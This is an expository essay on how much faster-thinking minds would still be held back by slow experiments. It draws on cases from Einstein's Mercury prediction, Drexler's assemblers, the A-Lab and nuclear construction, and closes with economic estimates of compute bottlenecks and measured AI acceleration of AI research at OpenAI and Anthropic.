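Le Verrier kept Newton's theory and proposed an unseen planet, Vulcan, close to the Sun. Thirteen years earlier he had explained a similar problem with Uranus in the same way, and astronomers had found Neptune almost exactly where he said it would be. This reasoning was wrong about Mercury, but astronomers could not tell that from the orbits alone. They had to look for Vulcan, and they searched for decades without finding it.

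In November 1915, Einstein calculated how far his theory would make an orbit turn each time the planet went round:

6πGM / (a(1 − e²)c²),

where M is the mass of the Sun, c is the speed of light, a is half the length of the ellipse and e measures how stretched it is. For Mercury this gives about 0.1 arcseconds per orbit. Mercury completes 415 orbits in a century, which makes 43 arcseconds. Astronomers could give Vulcan whatever mass and orbit would produce the right answer, but Einstein's formula contains nothing to adjust.

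Einstein compared his result with an observed value of 45 arcseconds, give or take 5. If the errors follow a bell curve, that observation is about 4 × 10¹⁷ times as probable under relativity as under Newton's theory without Vulcan, which amounts to 58 bits of evidence for relativity. A webcam could record millions of bits about an apple every second without providing any of that evidence.

Einstein did not have to wait for this test, because astronomers had already done the waiting. Le Verrier used observations that went back to 1697. If nobody had been watching Mercury, how long would a fast mind have had to wait? To measure a steady drift r to within a fraction f, using an instrument with error σ, an observer needs a time of roughly

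t = σ / (f × r).

Mercury's unexplained drift is 0.43 arcseconds a year. With an instrument accurate to one arcsecond, measuring it to within 10% takes about 23 years, or 23,000 subjective years for a kilo-em. An instrument a hundred times better shortens the wait to 85 days, about one orbit. NASA's MESSENGER spacecraft measured the drift more than a thousand times more precisely in four years, after taking more than six years to get into orbit around Mercury.

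Einstein had to wait for the next test. His theory predicted that the Sun would bend passing starlight by 1.75 arcseconds, which astronomers could check only during a total eclipse. They did so in May 1919, three and a half years after he finished the theory. The wait would have lasted 3,500 subjective years for a kilo-em.

### Choosing what to test

If an experiment will take years, a fast mind has good reason to choose it carefully. Researchers have begun to test how well AI systems do this by putting them in simulated worlds with unfamiliar physical laws, where results arrive almost immediately.

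In *DiscoverPhysics* (2026), Wiemann, Smith and colleagues built 22 such worlds, some with invisible particles or forces that change over time. The best model worked out half of them within five attempts. The two strongest models did better when they chose their own experiments than when a program chose at random, so judgement replaced some experimenting. Most of their failures came from experimenting too little. For example, one model missed that a force changed over time because it had measured at too few moments.

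In *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave models a harder task by not telling them there was anything to find. In one world, when a red ball and a blue ball collided, the red one turned blue and the blue one turned red, and they changed back when they collided again. Either the balls were exchanging colours or each was flipping between red and blue, and more collisions between a red ball and a blue one could not have shown which. OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra knocked two red balls together, and both stayed red, which ruled out flipping.

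The same model found and properly supported the hidden law in 16.7% of its runs, while eleven other models never did. When it could not build its own equipment, such as a pendulum, its rate fell to 4.8%. It went from seven successes to two, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain. Allowing it 500 steps instead of 100 made no difference, because it usually stopped after about 40. *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026), from the UK research agency ARIA, also reports mixed results. GPT-5.5 discovered all five rules of an invented chemistry, but no more than three of the five in invented worlds of physics, ecology and genetics.

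Zhang (2026), in the Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily, describes an attempt to have a model trained only on text from before 1900 repeat Einstein's kind of discovery. Its maker told it about experiments that had puzzled physicists at the time, and about Einstein's closed box. The model mostly failed, though it once suggested that light breaks up into many separate pulses, which is close to the idea of the photon. A model trained on so little text is a poor substitute for Einstein, so the result is weak evidence about what a better mind could do.

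### Which experiments thought can spare

Thought can replace an experiment when existing data imply the result. Einstein needed no new observations of Mercury to test general relativity, and a mind that has seen 20 frames of a falling apple can skip the next 2,000. It can also skip more collisions between a red ball and a blue one, or any other experiment, if all the remaining theories predict the same outcome.

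Thought can also shorten a search. Before 2012, physicists had used precise measurements of other particles to work out that the Higgs boson, if it existed, was probably fairly light, so they knew where to look. But some theories without a Higgs boson also fitted the data, and only collisions at high enough energy could rule them out. A kilo-em might have designed a better collider in an afternoon, but somebody would still have had to build it. Faster ways of building and testing equipment would have saved more time than further thought about the theory.

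Other experiments supply facts that no known theory implies. Nobody has derived the strength of gravity from anything more basic, so physicists still have to measure it, as Cavendish did. Biology has many such facts. *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype* points out that the *E. coli* strain in Lenski's experiment needs a mutation to switch on one of the two proteins it uses to live on citrate, while another common strain can switch on the same protein without a mutation. A mind that knew every law of physics would still have to examine the bacteria to learn this.

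## Building machines and materials

Much of the wait for the Higgs boson came from designing and building the collider. Engineers face the same sort of wait whenever they make a new machine or material. Some of it is physically unavoidable, as when a large casting has to cool. The rest exists only because nobody has found a quicker method, and a fast mind might find one. Engineers often find it hard to tell in advance which kind of wait they face.

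### The silicon crystal

The futurist Anders Sandberg once asked an email list what would most limit the speed at which intelligence could improve itself. He suggested seven candidates: economic growth, investment, experiments and other contact with the environment, the complexity of software, the supply of hardware, bandwidth, and speed-of-light delays.

The AI researchers Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel answer him in *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* (2011). They argue that once an AI understands its own design as well as a human expert would, nothing on the list is likely to stop it from reaching 100 to 1,000 times the human level. Several of their answers rely on faster hardware. For example, if the AI's software proved too complex to improve, the AI could run it unchanged on faster chips. Somebody would have to develop and make those chips, so their argument depends heavily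 on what they say about experiments.

They accept that some experiments may be impossible to speed up, but think nobody can tell which ones. Their example is a researcher who studies how chips are made and has to wait for a silicon crystal to grow. A more intelligent researcher might get the same information from a few tiny, quick experiments, even though the wait seems unavoidable.

Manufacturers pull such crystals out of molten silicon at roughly a millimetre a minute. A crystal two metres long therefore takes about a day and a half, which a kilo-em experiences as almost four years. Silicon gives off heat as it solidifies, and pulling too fast causes defects because the heat cannot escape in time. Clever experiments can shorten the time it takes to learn how to make something. For example, a researcher might learn enough about how the defects form from a few millimetres of crystal, grown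 in minutes. But a chip factory still needs the whole crystal.

### Would it be a coincidence?

Loosemore and Goertzel also argue more generally that there are probably faster ways to run experiments that nobody has found yet. Laboratories would get more done if they had more good scientists, but such people are scarce and expensive. If experiments were also running as fast as physics allows, science would have reached two unrelated limits at the same time, which would be a strange coincidence. If the number of scientists doubled, they expect that some of the newcomers would find a few faster methods. They add that companies complain about the cost of research staff, but not about how long physical processes take.

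Peter McCluskey replied in *Singularity Hypotheses* (2013), a book review on the blog Bayesian Investor. He argues that if faster experiments are as hard to get as more talent, wise spending would produce the same pattern without any coincidence. Suppose a faster furnace would save a laboratory more time than another chemist would. A sensible manager buys the furnace, and keeps buying equipment until the next pound would help just as much if spent on scientists. The laboratory is then short of both scientists and fast equipment, because the manager has balanced spending between them.

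McCluskey points out that people have little reason to complain about nature, since complaining does not speed it up. He also suspects that companies hire some researchers for status.

McCluskey's reply removes most of the evidence for the coincidence argument, but its conclusion could still be true. He grants that it would be odd if experiments had reached a literal physical limit. If managers have balanced their spending, faster experiments may be possible but are expensive at present. The balance would also shift if thinking became 1,000 times faster, because laboratories would have a strong reason to spend their money on equipment.

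### Ten times faster or a thousand times

The formula for a project's length can show how much faster experiments would need to be. If better methods divide the waiting time by w, the total speedup becomes

(C + W) / (C/k + W/w).

Suppose a project takes a person a year of thinking and a year of waiting for experiments. A mind that thinks 1,000 times faster (k = 1,000) can finish ten times sooner, in 73 days, if the experiments run five times faster (w = 5). To finish 1,000 times sooner, in 17.5 hours, it needs the experiments to run 1,000 times faster too (w = 1,000), so that a year's worth takes less than nine hours.

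The coincidence argument gives some support to the fivefold cut but almost none to the thousandfold cut. It would be surprising if present methods were already within a factor of five of the physical limit in every field, but Loosemore and Goertzel admit they have no solid basis for guessing where the limits lie. When they say their AI might produce 1,000 years of science in one year, they assume the disputed point that the speed of experiments would not matter much.

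In his reply, McCluskey sees no great difficulty in a thousandfold increase in intelligence over a century. He thinks slow experiments are an important obstacle to the same increase in days or weeks, but he doesn't rule it out.

### Drexler's small, fast machines

Cutting the wait a thousandfold would probably require an entirely different way of making things. The engineer Eric Drexler described one in *Engines of Creation* (1986). He imagined machines called assemblers, far smaller than a cell, that would build objects by putting molecules in place one at a time.

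Assemblers would be fast because they are small. An arm that is n times shorter can move back and forth n times as often, the same scaling rule that gives fast ems tiny bodies. An assembler's arm would be about 100 atoms long, or 50 million times shorter than a human arm. Drexler requires it to make only a million movements a second, which for its size is like a person moving an arm about once a minute. Some natural enzymes already process almost a million molecules a second.

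In *Engines of Creation*, Eric Drexler assumes that an assembler, with its computer and other equipment, would contain a billion atoms. If it handled a million atoms a second, it would copy itself in 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes. The copies would also copy themselves, so if the raw materials lasted, 36 doublings in ten hours would produce about 69 billion assemblers.

Large objects are harder to build. A sheet of assemblers that laid down 100 layers of atoms a second would take more than a year to build a slab one metre thick. Faster arms might finish it in a day, but Drexler calculates that they would give off enough heat per square metre to cook hundreds of steaks, which might ruin the machinery. He therefore wants small machines to make parts and larger machines to join them. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, quote his estimate that ten such stages,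 each joining 1,000 pieces, would be enough to build a car from molecules.

The scaling rule explains why ten stages need not take long. A block of 1,000 pieces is ten times as long as each piece, so the machines at one stage can be ten times smaller than those at the next, and ten times as fast. If the largest robots fit one piece a second, the last stage takes 1,000 seconds, the one before it 100, and so on:

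1,000 + 100 + 10 + … ≈ 1,111 seconds.

With enough small machines to make all the pieces in parallel, the car would be ready in under 19 minutes, which would feel like nearly 13 days to a kilo-em. Almost all of that time goes on the final stage, where the robots are as large and slow as ordinary ones.

Drexler later dropped the idea of tiny self-copying machines in favour of factories that might fit on a desk. In *Engines of Creation 2.0* (2006), he writes that a 10-kilogram factory should be able to produce 10 kilograms of goods in hours or less.

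He also expects engineers to need fewer experiments. They now have to test a new alloy because nobody can predict how tiny cracks will spread through it after it bends ten million times. An object with every atom in its intended place should behave more predictably, so designers could calculate its behavior instead of testing it. This is plausible for parts that engineers already understand well, but the first generation of atomically precise parts would need a lot of testing.

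### Can anyone build them?

In *Molecular nanotechnology, Drexler and Nanosystems*, a post on the blog Soft Machines, the physicist Richard Jones finds no obvious errors in Drexler's technical book *Nanosystems*. He agrees that molecular machines are possible, since living cells are full of them. But Drexler's designs resemble ordinary machinery made very small, and at that scale surfaces attract each other strongly and the random motion of molecules shakes every part. Jones believes that Drexler's supporters seriously underestimate the trouble this would cause, especially outside a very cold vacuum. He also says that many vital components are still "black boxes" and that the gap between present technology and the designs is huge. In the comments, written around 2005, the physicist Philip Moriarty points out that nobody had demonstrated even one of the book's basic assembly steps.

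The Nobel Prize-winning chemist Richard Smalley argued that an assembler's fingers would be too fat and too sticky to place single atoms, because the fingers would be made of atoms too. Drexler replies that Smalley refuted only the popular idea of tiny robots. He prefers the judgement of a US National Research Council committee that reviewed his work in 2006. By his account, the committee found that the speed and error rates of such machines can be calculated in theory but not predicted with confidence, and it asked for experiments. That seems fair, because the figure of a million movements a second came from a calculation about a machine that nobody had built.

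In *My Critique Of Drexler*, Hanson agrees that physical law allows far faster production, but says we can infer little from this about how soon it will arrive. He guesses that in the 27 years after Drexler's first book, the world came 10% to 30% of the way, which leaves one to three centuries. Kilo-ems could do three centuries of thinking in less than four months, but they would have to do the experiments that lead to the first assembler with today's slow equipment.

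### What would still be slow

Fast minds would still have to wait even if Drexler turned out to be right. His book describes AI engineers that think a million times faster than the brain and do a year's design work in ten seconds. The 1,000 seconds an assembler would need to copy itself would feel to them like 32 years.

Heat would still limit how quickly anyone could build a large object, and heavy goods would still take time to move. Some tests would also remain slow. Bending a part ten million times takes 12 days at ten bends a second, though engineers can vibrate a small sample 20,000 times a second and finish in about eight minutes. Rusting is harder to speed up. Engineers can use salt and heat to make a bridge cable rust faster, but they then have to trust that the harsher test predicts how the cable will rust over 30 years on the bridge.

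*Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, from the online companion to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is more optimistic about speed. It assumes that machine superintelligences would think at least 10,000 times faster than people, and argues that the need for physical tests probably would not slow them much. This is more plausible for small devices made by working assemblers than for the research needed to invent the assemblers.

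### The A-Lab

Engineers can already speed up some experiments with robots. In a self-driving laboratory, robots carry out experiments, and software analyses each result and chooses the next experiment. One of the best known is the A-Lab in Berkeley, California, which makes inorganic powders. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) describe its first results in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*.

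The researchers gave the laboratory 57 target compounds, most of which calculations had predicted to be stable. Software trained on published recipes suggested ingredients and temperatures. Robots mixed the powders, heated them in one of four furnaces, ground up the product and examined it with X-rays, which scatter differently from different crystals. If the target made up less than half of the product, another program could plan a new recipe. In 17 days the laboratory tried 353 recipes and made 36 of the 57 compounds.

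The main improvement was throughput of about 21 recipes a day without a break. Better choice of experiments helped less. Recipes based on published work produced 30 of the 36 compounds, and recipes from the program that learned from failures produced the other six. The program also skipped a recipe if an earlier one had led to the same intermediate products, which cut the number of possible recipes by up to 80%.

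Latency did not improve much. Each sample spent four hours at full temperature, which a kilo-em would experience as 167 days, and some needed longer. Slow reactions accounted for 11 of the 17 clear failures. The researchers obtained two more of the compounds by regrinding some of the failed samples and heating them to higher temperatures.

The paper originally reported 41 new compounds out of 58 targets. According to Chemistry World, the chemist Robert Palgrave soon pointed out "very serious problems" with the paper, including the quality of its analysis. Palgrave, Leslie Schoop and others then published a full critique, *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*. Gerbrand Ceder, who runs the laboratory, conceded that a human could analyse the X-ray data better, according to VentureBeat's *AI meets materials science*.

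In a later *Author Correction*, the researchers explained that they had meant the compounds were new to the laboratory's software, not necessarily to science. They removed one compound because it had been in the training data, and checked the other 40 by hand. They confirmed 36 and could not settle the remaining four. Much of the time this checking took was spent thinking. A kilo-em with an expert's skills could have gone through the X-ray data and the older literature before the next batch left the furnace, although some of the doubtful samples might have needed new measurements.

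### Newer automated laboratories

The A-Lab now works at roughly 100 times the speed of a human researcher, according to Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* (2026). Most of this gain is probably in throughput, since using robots doesn't make the powders react faster. The laboratory is installing a furnace system that will monitor each reaction as it happens. Researchers would learn more from each sample, and each experiment would take less time if they could stop heating as soon as the reaction finished.

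Another new laboratory searches for heat-resistant coatings. AZoRobotics' *AI-Powered Robotic Laboratory Paves the Way for Discovering Next-Generation Heat-Resistant Coatings* (2026) reports that the lab automates everything from weighing the ingredients to taking samples out of the furnace. This should raise throughput and, by removing idle time between steps, shorten latency a little.

Biology has the largest number of experiments. The drug company Recursion can run up to 2.2 million a week on cells, or nearly four a second. This increases throughput, but the cells still take as long as ever to respond.

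In a project by OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks, an AI agent designed mixtures for making proteins without living cells. Ginkgo's robots tested more than 36,000 mixtures over several rounds, far faster than people could by hand, and the agent used each round's results to choose the next mixtures. Scientific American reports that the resulting production cost was 40% lower than a published benchmark. The saving alone doesn't show how much came from the speed of testing and how much from the agent's choices.

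Adesiji, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs*, measure separately how well the software chooses experiments. They define an acceleration factor as the number of experiments a reference method needs to reach a given result, divided by the number the software needs. Across 63 comparisons from 42 studies, the median factor is 6. It tends to be higher when there are more ingredients or settings to vary. However, most studies compared the software with random choice. A good chemist would do better than that, so the software's advantage over a human expert is probably smaller.

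Running fewer experiments does not always take less time. Software that uses each result to choose the next experiment has to run them one after another, but randomly chosen experiments can all run at once. Suppose a random search needs 600 experiments, the software needs 100, and each lasts a day. With one bench, the software finishes in 100 days and the random search in 600. With six benches, both take 100 days. With 600 benches, the random search takes a single day. Many laboratories compromise by having the software choose several experiments at a time.

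People in the field disagree about what limits their progress. Andrew Beam of Lila Sciences, a start-up that builds AI for scientific reasoning, told Scientific American that intelligence, not throughput, limits most discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize. This is close to Loosemore and Goertzel's position, though Beam has a commercial interest in it. Ceder is more concerned with latency. He says people do not stay intellectually engaged with a question when they have to wait three months for an answer. A kilo-em would experience the same three-month wait as 250 years.

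### A chip factory and a nuclear reactor

A laboratory can test small samples, but a factory or power station has to be built at full size. The Taiwanese company TSMC announced its first chip factory in Arizona in 2020. The utility Georgia Power and its partners applied to build a nuclear reactor, Vogtle 3, in 2008.

| Project | Stage | Dates | Months | Subjective years for a kilo-em |
|---|---|---|---|---|
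| Chip factory | Announcement to start of construction | May 2020 to April 2021 | 11 | 900 |
| | Construction, up to the first equipment | April 2021 to December 2022 | 20 | 1,700 |
| | Installing equipment and starting production | December 2022 to late 2024 | About 23 | 1,900 |
| Reactor | Review of the licence application | March 2008 to February 2012 | 47 | 3,900 |
| | Preparation, up to the first concrete for the reactor | February 2012 to March 2013 | 13 | 1,100 |
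| | Construction, up to loading the fuel | March 2013 to October 2022 | 115 | 9,600 |
| | Start-up and tests | October 2022 to July 2023 | 9 | 800 |

TSMC's chip factory in Arizona took about four and a half years in all. Its factory in Kumamoto, Japan, announced in November 2021, took only 37 months. The comparison isn't exact because the Japanese factory makes older and simpler chips, but TSMC also blamed a shortage of skilled workers for delays in Arizona.

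Even a finished factory takes a long time to make a chip. A silicon wafer goes through hundreds of steps, which take about three months for an advanced chip. If engineers had to wait for finished chips before each change to the process, they could make only about four changes a year. They avoid some of the waiting by running wafers through a few steps at a time, much as Loosemore and Goertzel suggest, but the final check on a new process still needs a complete run.

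Vogtle 3 took more than 15 years in all. Construction began before the detailed design was complete, a lot of work had to be redone, and its supplier, Westinghouse, went bankrupt in 2017. The reactor took more than ten years to go from first concrete to commercial operation, while the sixth reactor at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa in Japan took four in the 1990s. Better planning could therefore have saved several years with methods that already existed. A team of kilo-ems could have finished every drawing and planned every delivery before anyone poured concrete.

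Other power stations go up much faster. Builders can often put up a solar farm in about a year, but developers also have to wait for permission to connect to the grid. The typical US power project completed in 2023 had applied for its connection about five years earlier.

If Vogtle 3 had been built ten times faster, it would have gone from application to commercial operation in about 18 months. Start-up and tests would have taken half of that time unless the owners could have shortened them too. At 1,000 times faster, the whole project would have had to fit into less than six days, but the reactor vessel's sea crossing from South Korea alone took longer than that.

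## AI research that waits for computing experiments

AI researchers run their experiments on computers, so they don't have to wait for powders to react or concrete to set, but many experiments still take days or weeks. People have measured the balance between thinking and experiment more closely in AI development than in any other field. Economists can use salaries and chip prices to compare the two, and because AI now does some of the thinking, they can look for its effect on the pace of research.

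### Why researchers have to train models

A language model learns by repeatedly predicting the next piece of a text. After each batch of predictions, a program adjusts billions of numbers inside the model so that it would have done slightly better. When a researcher thinks of a new way to make these adjustments, no existing theory can reliably show whether it is an improvement. The researcher has to train one model with the new method and one without it, and can compare them only when the training ends.

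Small models take little computing to train, but a method that improves a small model may not help a large one, or may even make it worse. Researchers therefore test a promising idea on models of several sizes, ending with some not much smaller than the company's largest.

Extra chips shorten a training run only up to a point, because each adjustment to the model builds on the one before and the chips have to share their results for each one. Greenblatt and Lifland (2025), in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, imagine a future company with methods efficient enough to train a model about as good as GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, in a week on 100 of Nvidia's H100 AI chips.

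Suppose a researcher needs three days to program a change and a week to train a model with it. The formula T = C/k + W gives a total of ten days for a person, 7.3 days for someone who programs ten times faster, and seven days and four minutes for a kilo-em. The kilo-em could prepare thousands of other changes during the week, but each would need its own chips for training.

### A formula for research output

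The project formula treats the waiting time as fixed. Economists often use a more flexible formula, which lets thinking replace experiments to some extent:

Y = [aL^r + (1 − a)E^r]^(1/r).

Y is research output, L is thinking labour, E is the number of experiments, and a is the weight given to thinking, between 0 and 1. The exponent r can take any value up to 1, and a higher value means thinking replaces experiments more easily. Economists usually report the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − r), which is above 1 when r is positive and below 1 when r is negative.

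Suppose a = 0.5, and L and E both start at 1. If kilo-ems replaced an equal number of human researchers, L would rise to 1,000.

| r | σ | Output with 1,000 times the thinking | Thinking needed to make up for losing half the experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towards −∞ | 0 | 1 | No amount is enough |
| −1 | 0.5 | 2 | No amount is enough |
| Towards 0 | 1 | 32 | 2 times as much |
| 0.5 | 2 | 266 | 1.7 times as much |
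| 1 | Infinite | 500 | 1.5 times as much |

At r = −1, the formula becomes Y = 1 / (0.5/L + 0.5/E). This is another form of the project formula, for a project that starts with equal amounts of thinking and waiting, so faster thinking can at most double its output. Output has a similar ceiling at every negative value of r. When r is zero or positive, there is no ceiling, and enough thinking can make up for any shortage of experiments.

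The dispute is about r, and it matters especially to people who ask whether AI could rapidly improve itself, because an AI that does AI research adds to L each time it succeeds. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out what unlimited growth would require if the number of chips stayed the same. Such growth is at least possible if r is positive, but if r is negative, each improvement would have to make the next one easier to find, which they consider fairly implausible.

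### Two estimates from the same data

Whitfill and Wu also tried to measure σ from what AI companies buy. When computing gets cheaper relative to salaries, a company that can easily replace researchers with computing will buy much more computing for each researcher. σ is the percentage by which computing per researcher rises when salaries rise by 1% relative to the price of computing. They collected 27 sets of yearly figures from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, covering 2014 to 2024.

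They first let E stand for the total computing used in research. This gave σ = 2.58, or r = 0.61. With that value, 1,000 times as much thinking would raise output about 330-fold.

They then defined E as the number of experiments close in size to the company's largest models. Chips became much cheaper over the decade, but the largest models grew so quickly that the cost of one such experiment rose faster than salaries. Companies still shifted spending from salaries to computing, as they would if researchers could not do without those experiments. This time they estimated σ at −0.10. The formula does not allow a negative σ, but the margin of error includes zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra thinking adds nothing unless the number of experiments also rises.

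Both estimates rest on weak data. AI companies rarely publish how much computing they use for research. Whitfill and Wu relied on a news report that OpenAI spent a third as much on computing for research as on computing for training in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company and every year. In the second version, using a fixed ratio means assuming that the number of large experiments never changed, and they warn that the result could be badly wrong. They also estimated many salaries from sources such as job adverts, and their headcounts include staff who do no research.

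The first version uses better data, but accounting for the size of training runs changed its result, which should not have happened if the version were correct. The result is also sensitive to how the price of computing is calculated. One alternative method lowers σ from 2.58 to 0.89. With 1,000 times the thinking, that would cut the gain from about 330-fold to 16-fold.

Later papers have not settled the matter. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists computing for experiments as a possible bottleneck and cites Whitfill and Wu as evidence. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) also cites them but leaves this bottleneck out of its model.

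### The slow corporation

Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote most of the essay on slow corporations, approaches the question with a thought experiment in which three AI companies have the same total amount of computing but very different amounts of time and staff.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
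| Quality of staff | Typical of a leading AI company | Mixed, with some of the best | All as good as the world's best 100 |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total computing, in chip-years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

NormalCorp resembles a leading AI company a few years from now. AutomatedCorp is the same company after AI researchers have taken over. Each thinks 50 times faster than a person, so they do 50 years of work in one calendar year. Greenblatt asks readers to ignore that this set-up would also let AutomatedCorp continue a single training run for decades.

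Greenblatt and Lifland ask how long NormalCorp would need to match what SlowCorp achieves in its week, and Greenblatt estimates at most a tenth of NormalCorp's year. SlowCorp would therefore make no more than a tenth of NormalCorp's progress, even with the same amount of computing. The step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is about as large, so it should speed up progress at least tenfold, and Greenblatt's best guess is 20-fold. Anyone who expects slower researchers to greatly reduce progress, but faster ones to add little, needs to explain why the two cases differ.

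A negative r would explain it. The formula gives the following results for a change in speed alone, again with a = 0.5 and L and E both starting at 1.

| r | Researchers 50 times slower | Researchers 50 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | Output falls to 1/26 | Output rises 2-fold |
| Towards 0 | Output falls to 1/7 | Output rises 7-fold |
| 0.5 | Output falls to 1/3 | Output rises 16-fold |

The two effects are equal only when r is zero. Someone who believes r is −1 can agree that SlowCorp would achieve almost nothing and still expect AutomatedCorp to progress only twice as fast as NormalCorp.

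Greenblatt anticipates this objection and illustrates it with a wheat farm. The farm would lose most of its crop with a hundredth of its usual water, but a hundred times the usual amount would hardly increase the harvest. The same would be true of AI companies if they already balanced their spending on staff and chips, as McCluskey suggested laboratory managers do with scientists and equipment.

Greenblatt doubts that today's balance between thinking speed and chips is special, because the computing used in AI research grew more than ten-million-fold in about 12 years and progress continued throughout. Companies also cannot pay for researchers who think 50 times faster, so they have never been able to find the best balance. Greenblatt adds that aliens who thought 50 times more slowly than people could wrongly conclude from the same argument that thinking at human speed would barely help them.

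A reader replied to the first point that research is limited by the number of experiments near the size of the largest models, and that this number did not grow ten-million-fold, because the models grew too. Whitfill and Wu's two estimates differ on the same issue.

The thought experiment also makes SlowCorp look worse than it needs to. A company that had always had few researchers and a vast number of chips would have automated much of its testing and found ways to finish training runs in a day. It might achieve far more in its week than a company that had just lost most of its staff, which would weaken the argument for a large speedup at AutomatedCorp.

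### Getting more from each experiment

If large experiments are scarce, better judgement might still help researchers learn more from them. According to Whitfill and Wu, researchers can design each experiment more carefully, choose more promising ideas, or use small models to work out the details before they train a large one.

Predicting the results of large experiments from small ones could save the most computing. Whitfill and Wu call this gain x. If a researcher can reliably predict how a method will work at full size from a model that uses a thousandth of the computing, x is 1,000, and the chips for one full-sized experiment can run 1,000 useful small ones. Their estimates treat x as fixed. A fast mind that spent centuries studying why some methods stop working in larger models might raise x, which would increase E without any new chips.

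Greenblatt suggests that AutomatedCorp could build models that use about a thousandth of the computing that a leading company might otherwise use, and run many experiments close to that size. Greenblatt estimates that this would set the company back a little over four years in its progress on methods. At 20 times the normal pace, it would make up the loss in about two and a half months.

The same reader doubted that small experiments could have produced some of the most important advances. GPT-2, a language model from 2019, was probably too weak to learn to use tools or reason in steps, so researchers would have learned nothing about how to teach those skills from tests on models of that size. This is a good reason to expect that useful experiments require models of some minimum size, but that minimum need not rise whenever companies build larger models. As methods improve, researchers can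 also train a model of any given ability with fewer chips.

Better judgement would not make chips plentiful, though. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models for security reasons. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in the week after the restriction, the number of chips assigned to reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on Astra-class models fell by 59%, but other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity. Researchers evidently had other uses for the chips. This suggests that computing was scarce, but it doesn't show how well more thinking could have replaced it.

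In Greenblatt's scenario, the AI researchers' thinking takes up a fifth of the company's computing, which leaves less for experiments. At OpenAI, the median researcher was already using more than $600 worth of AI a day by mid-August, at the prices customers pay. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports use of up to $23,000 a day.

### How much research AI does

By then, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day its human research staff worked. Experiments per researcher reached a record in August, although the company had also acquired many more chips since 2025. When the agents succeeded at tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, a human still had to intervene at least once in more than half of the cases.

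In November, OpenAI published new figures in a follow-up subtitled *The jagged frontier*. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the estimated share of tasks that agents completed without human help.

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also depended on the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users.

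Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that the company's own model, Claude, led 26% of its research and development under human supervision in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so it depends on how well they judge which work counts as led by AI.

These figures describe who does the work and how often it succeeds, but progress can be much slower than they suggest. An agent that monitors a training run frees a researcher to do something else and may catch a fault early, but a run that goes well takes as long as before. People can become the bottleneck too. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that once Claude was producing more code, Anthropic had to wait for people to review it, which it called a textbook case of Amdahl's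 law. OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind its figures for agents, and says computing may hold research back more as other bottlenecks shrink.

### How much faster progress has become

The best measure of overall progress comes from METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems. Its staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's data and interviewing about 15 of the company's employees for the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic's models had improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half.

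Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports a main estimate of 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, based on an index that combines many benchmark scores. Other analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR is confident that faster growth in training computing does not explain the acceleration, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of it. Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

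Benchmarks may also overstate progress on real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the tasks that models complete inside companies with forecasts based on benchmark scores. At an 80% success rate, the forecast tasks were 33 times as long as those the models completed at OpenAI, and 41 times as long as those at Google. Progress could still have sped up, since models could improve twice as fast at both benchmark tasks and real work and still be much worse at real work.

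Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that, allowing for uncertainty, AI methods have been improving two to three times as fast as before. The estimate starts from the fact that models improve through both more computing and better methods. If each had supplied half of the earlier progress, and the contribution from computing did not speed up, methods would have to improve three times as fast to account for a doubling of the overall pace.

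Developing better methods takes both thinking and experiments. Cotra gives the two equal weight and uses the formula with r approaching zero, so output rises with the square root of thinking. Producing two to three times the output then requires four to nine times as much thinking. Cotra raises this to perhaps ten times, because researchers who progress faster also use up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report a speedup of about 12 times.

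Cotra compares this to researchers living through ten days for every day that passes outside, a speedup of k = 10. If the comparison is right, Anthropic is the closest thing yet to a measured case of fast minds doing research, and a tenfold speedup has roughly doubled its progress.

Cotra assumes a value for r, so the argument cannot establish it, but working backwards gives a rough estimate. If thinking has become 12 times faster and methods are improving two to three times as fast, then r is between about −0.8 and −0.2, still assuming equal weights. If ideas have also become harder to find, research output has risen more than the results show, and r is closer to zero.

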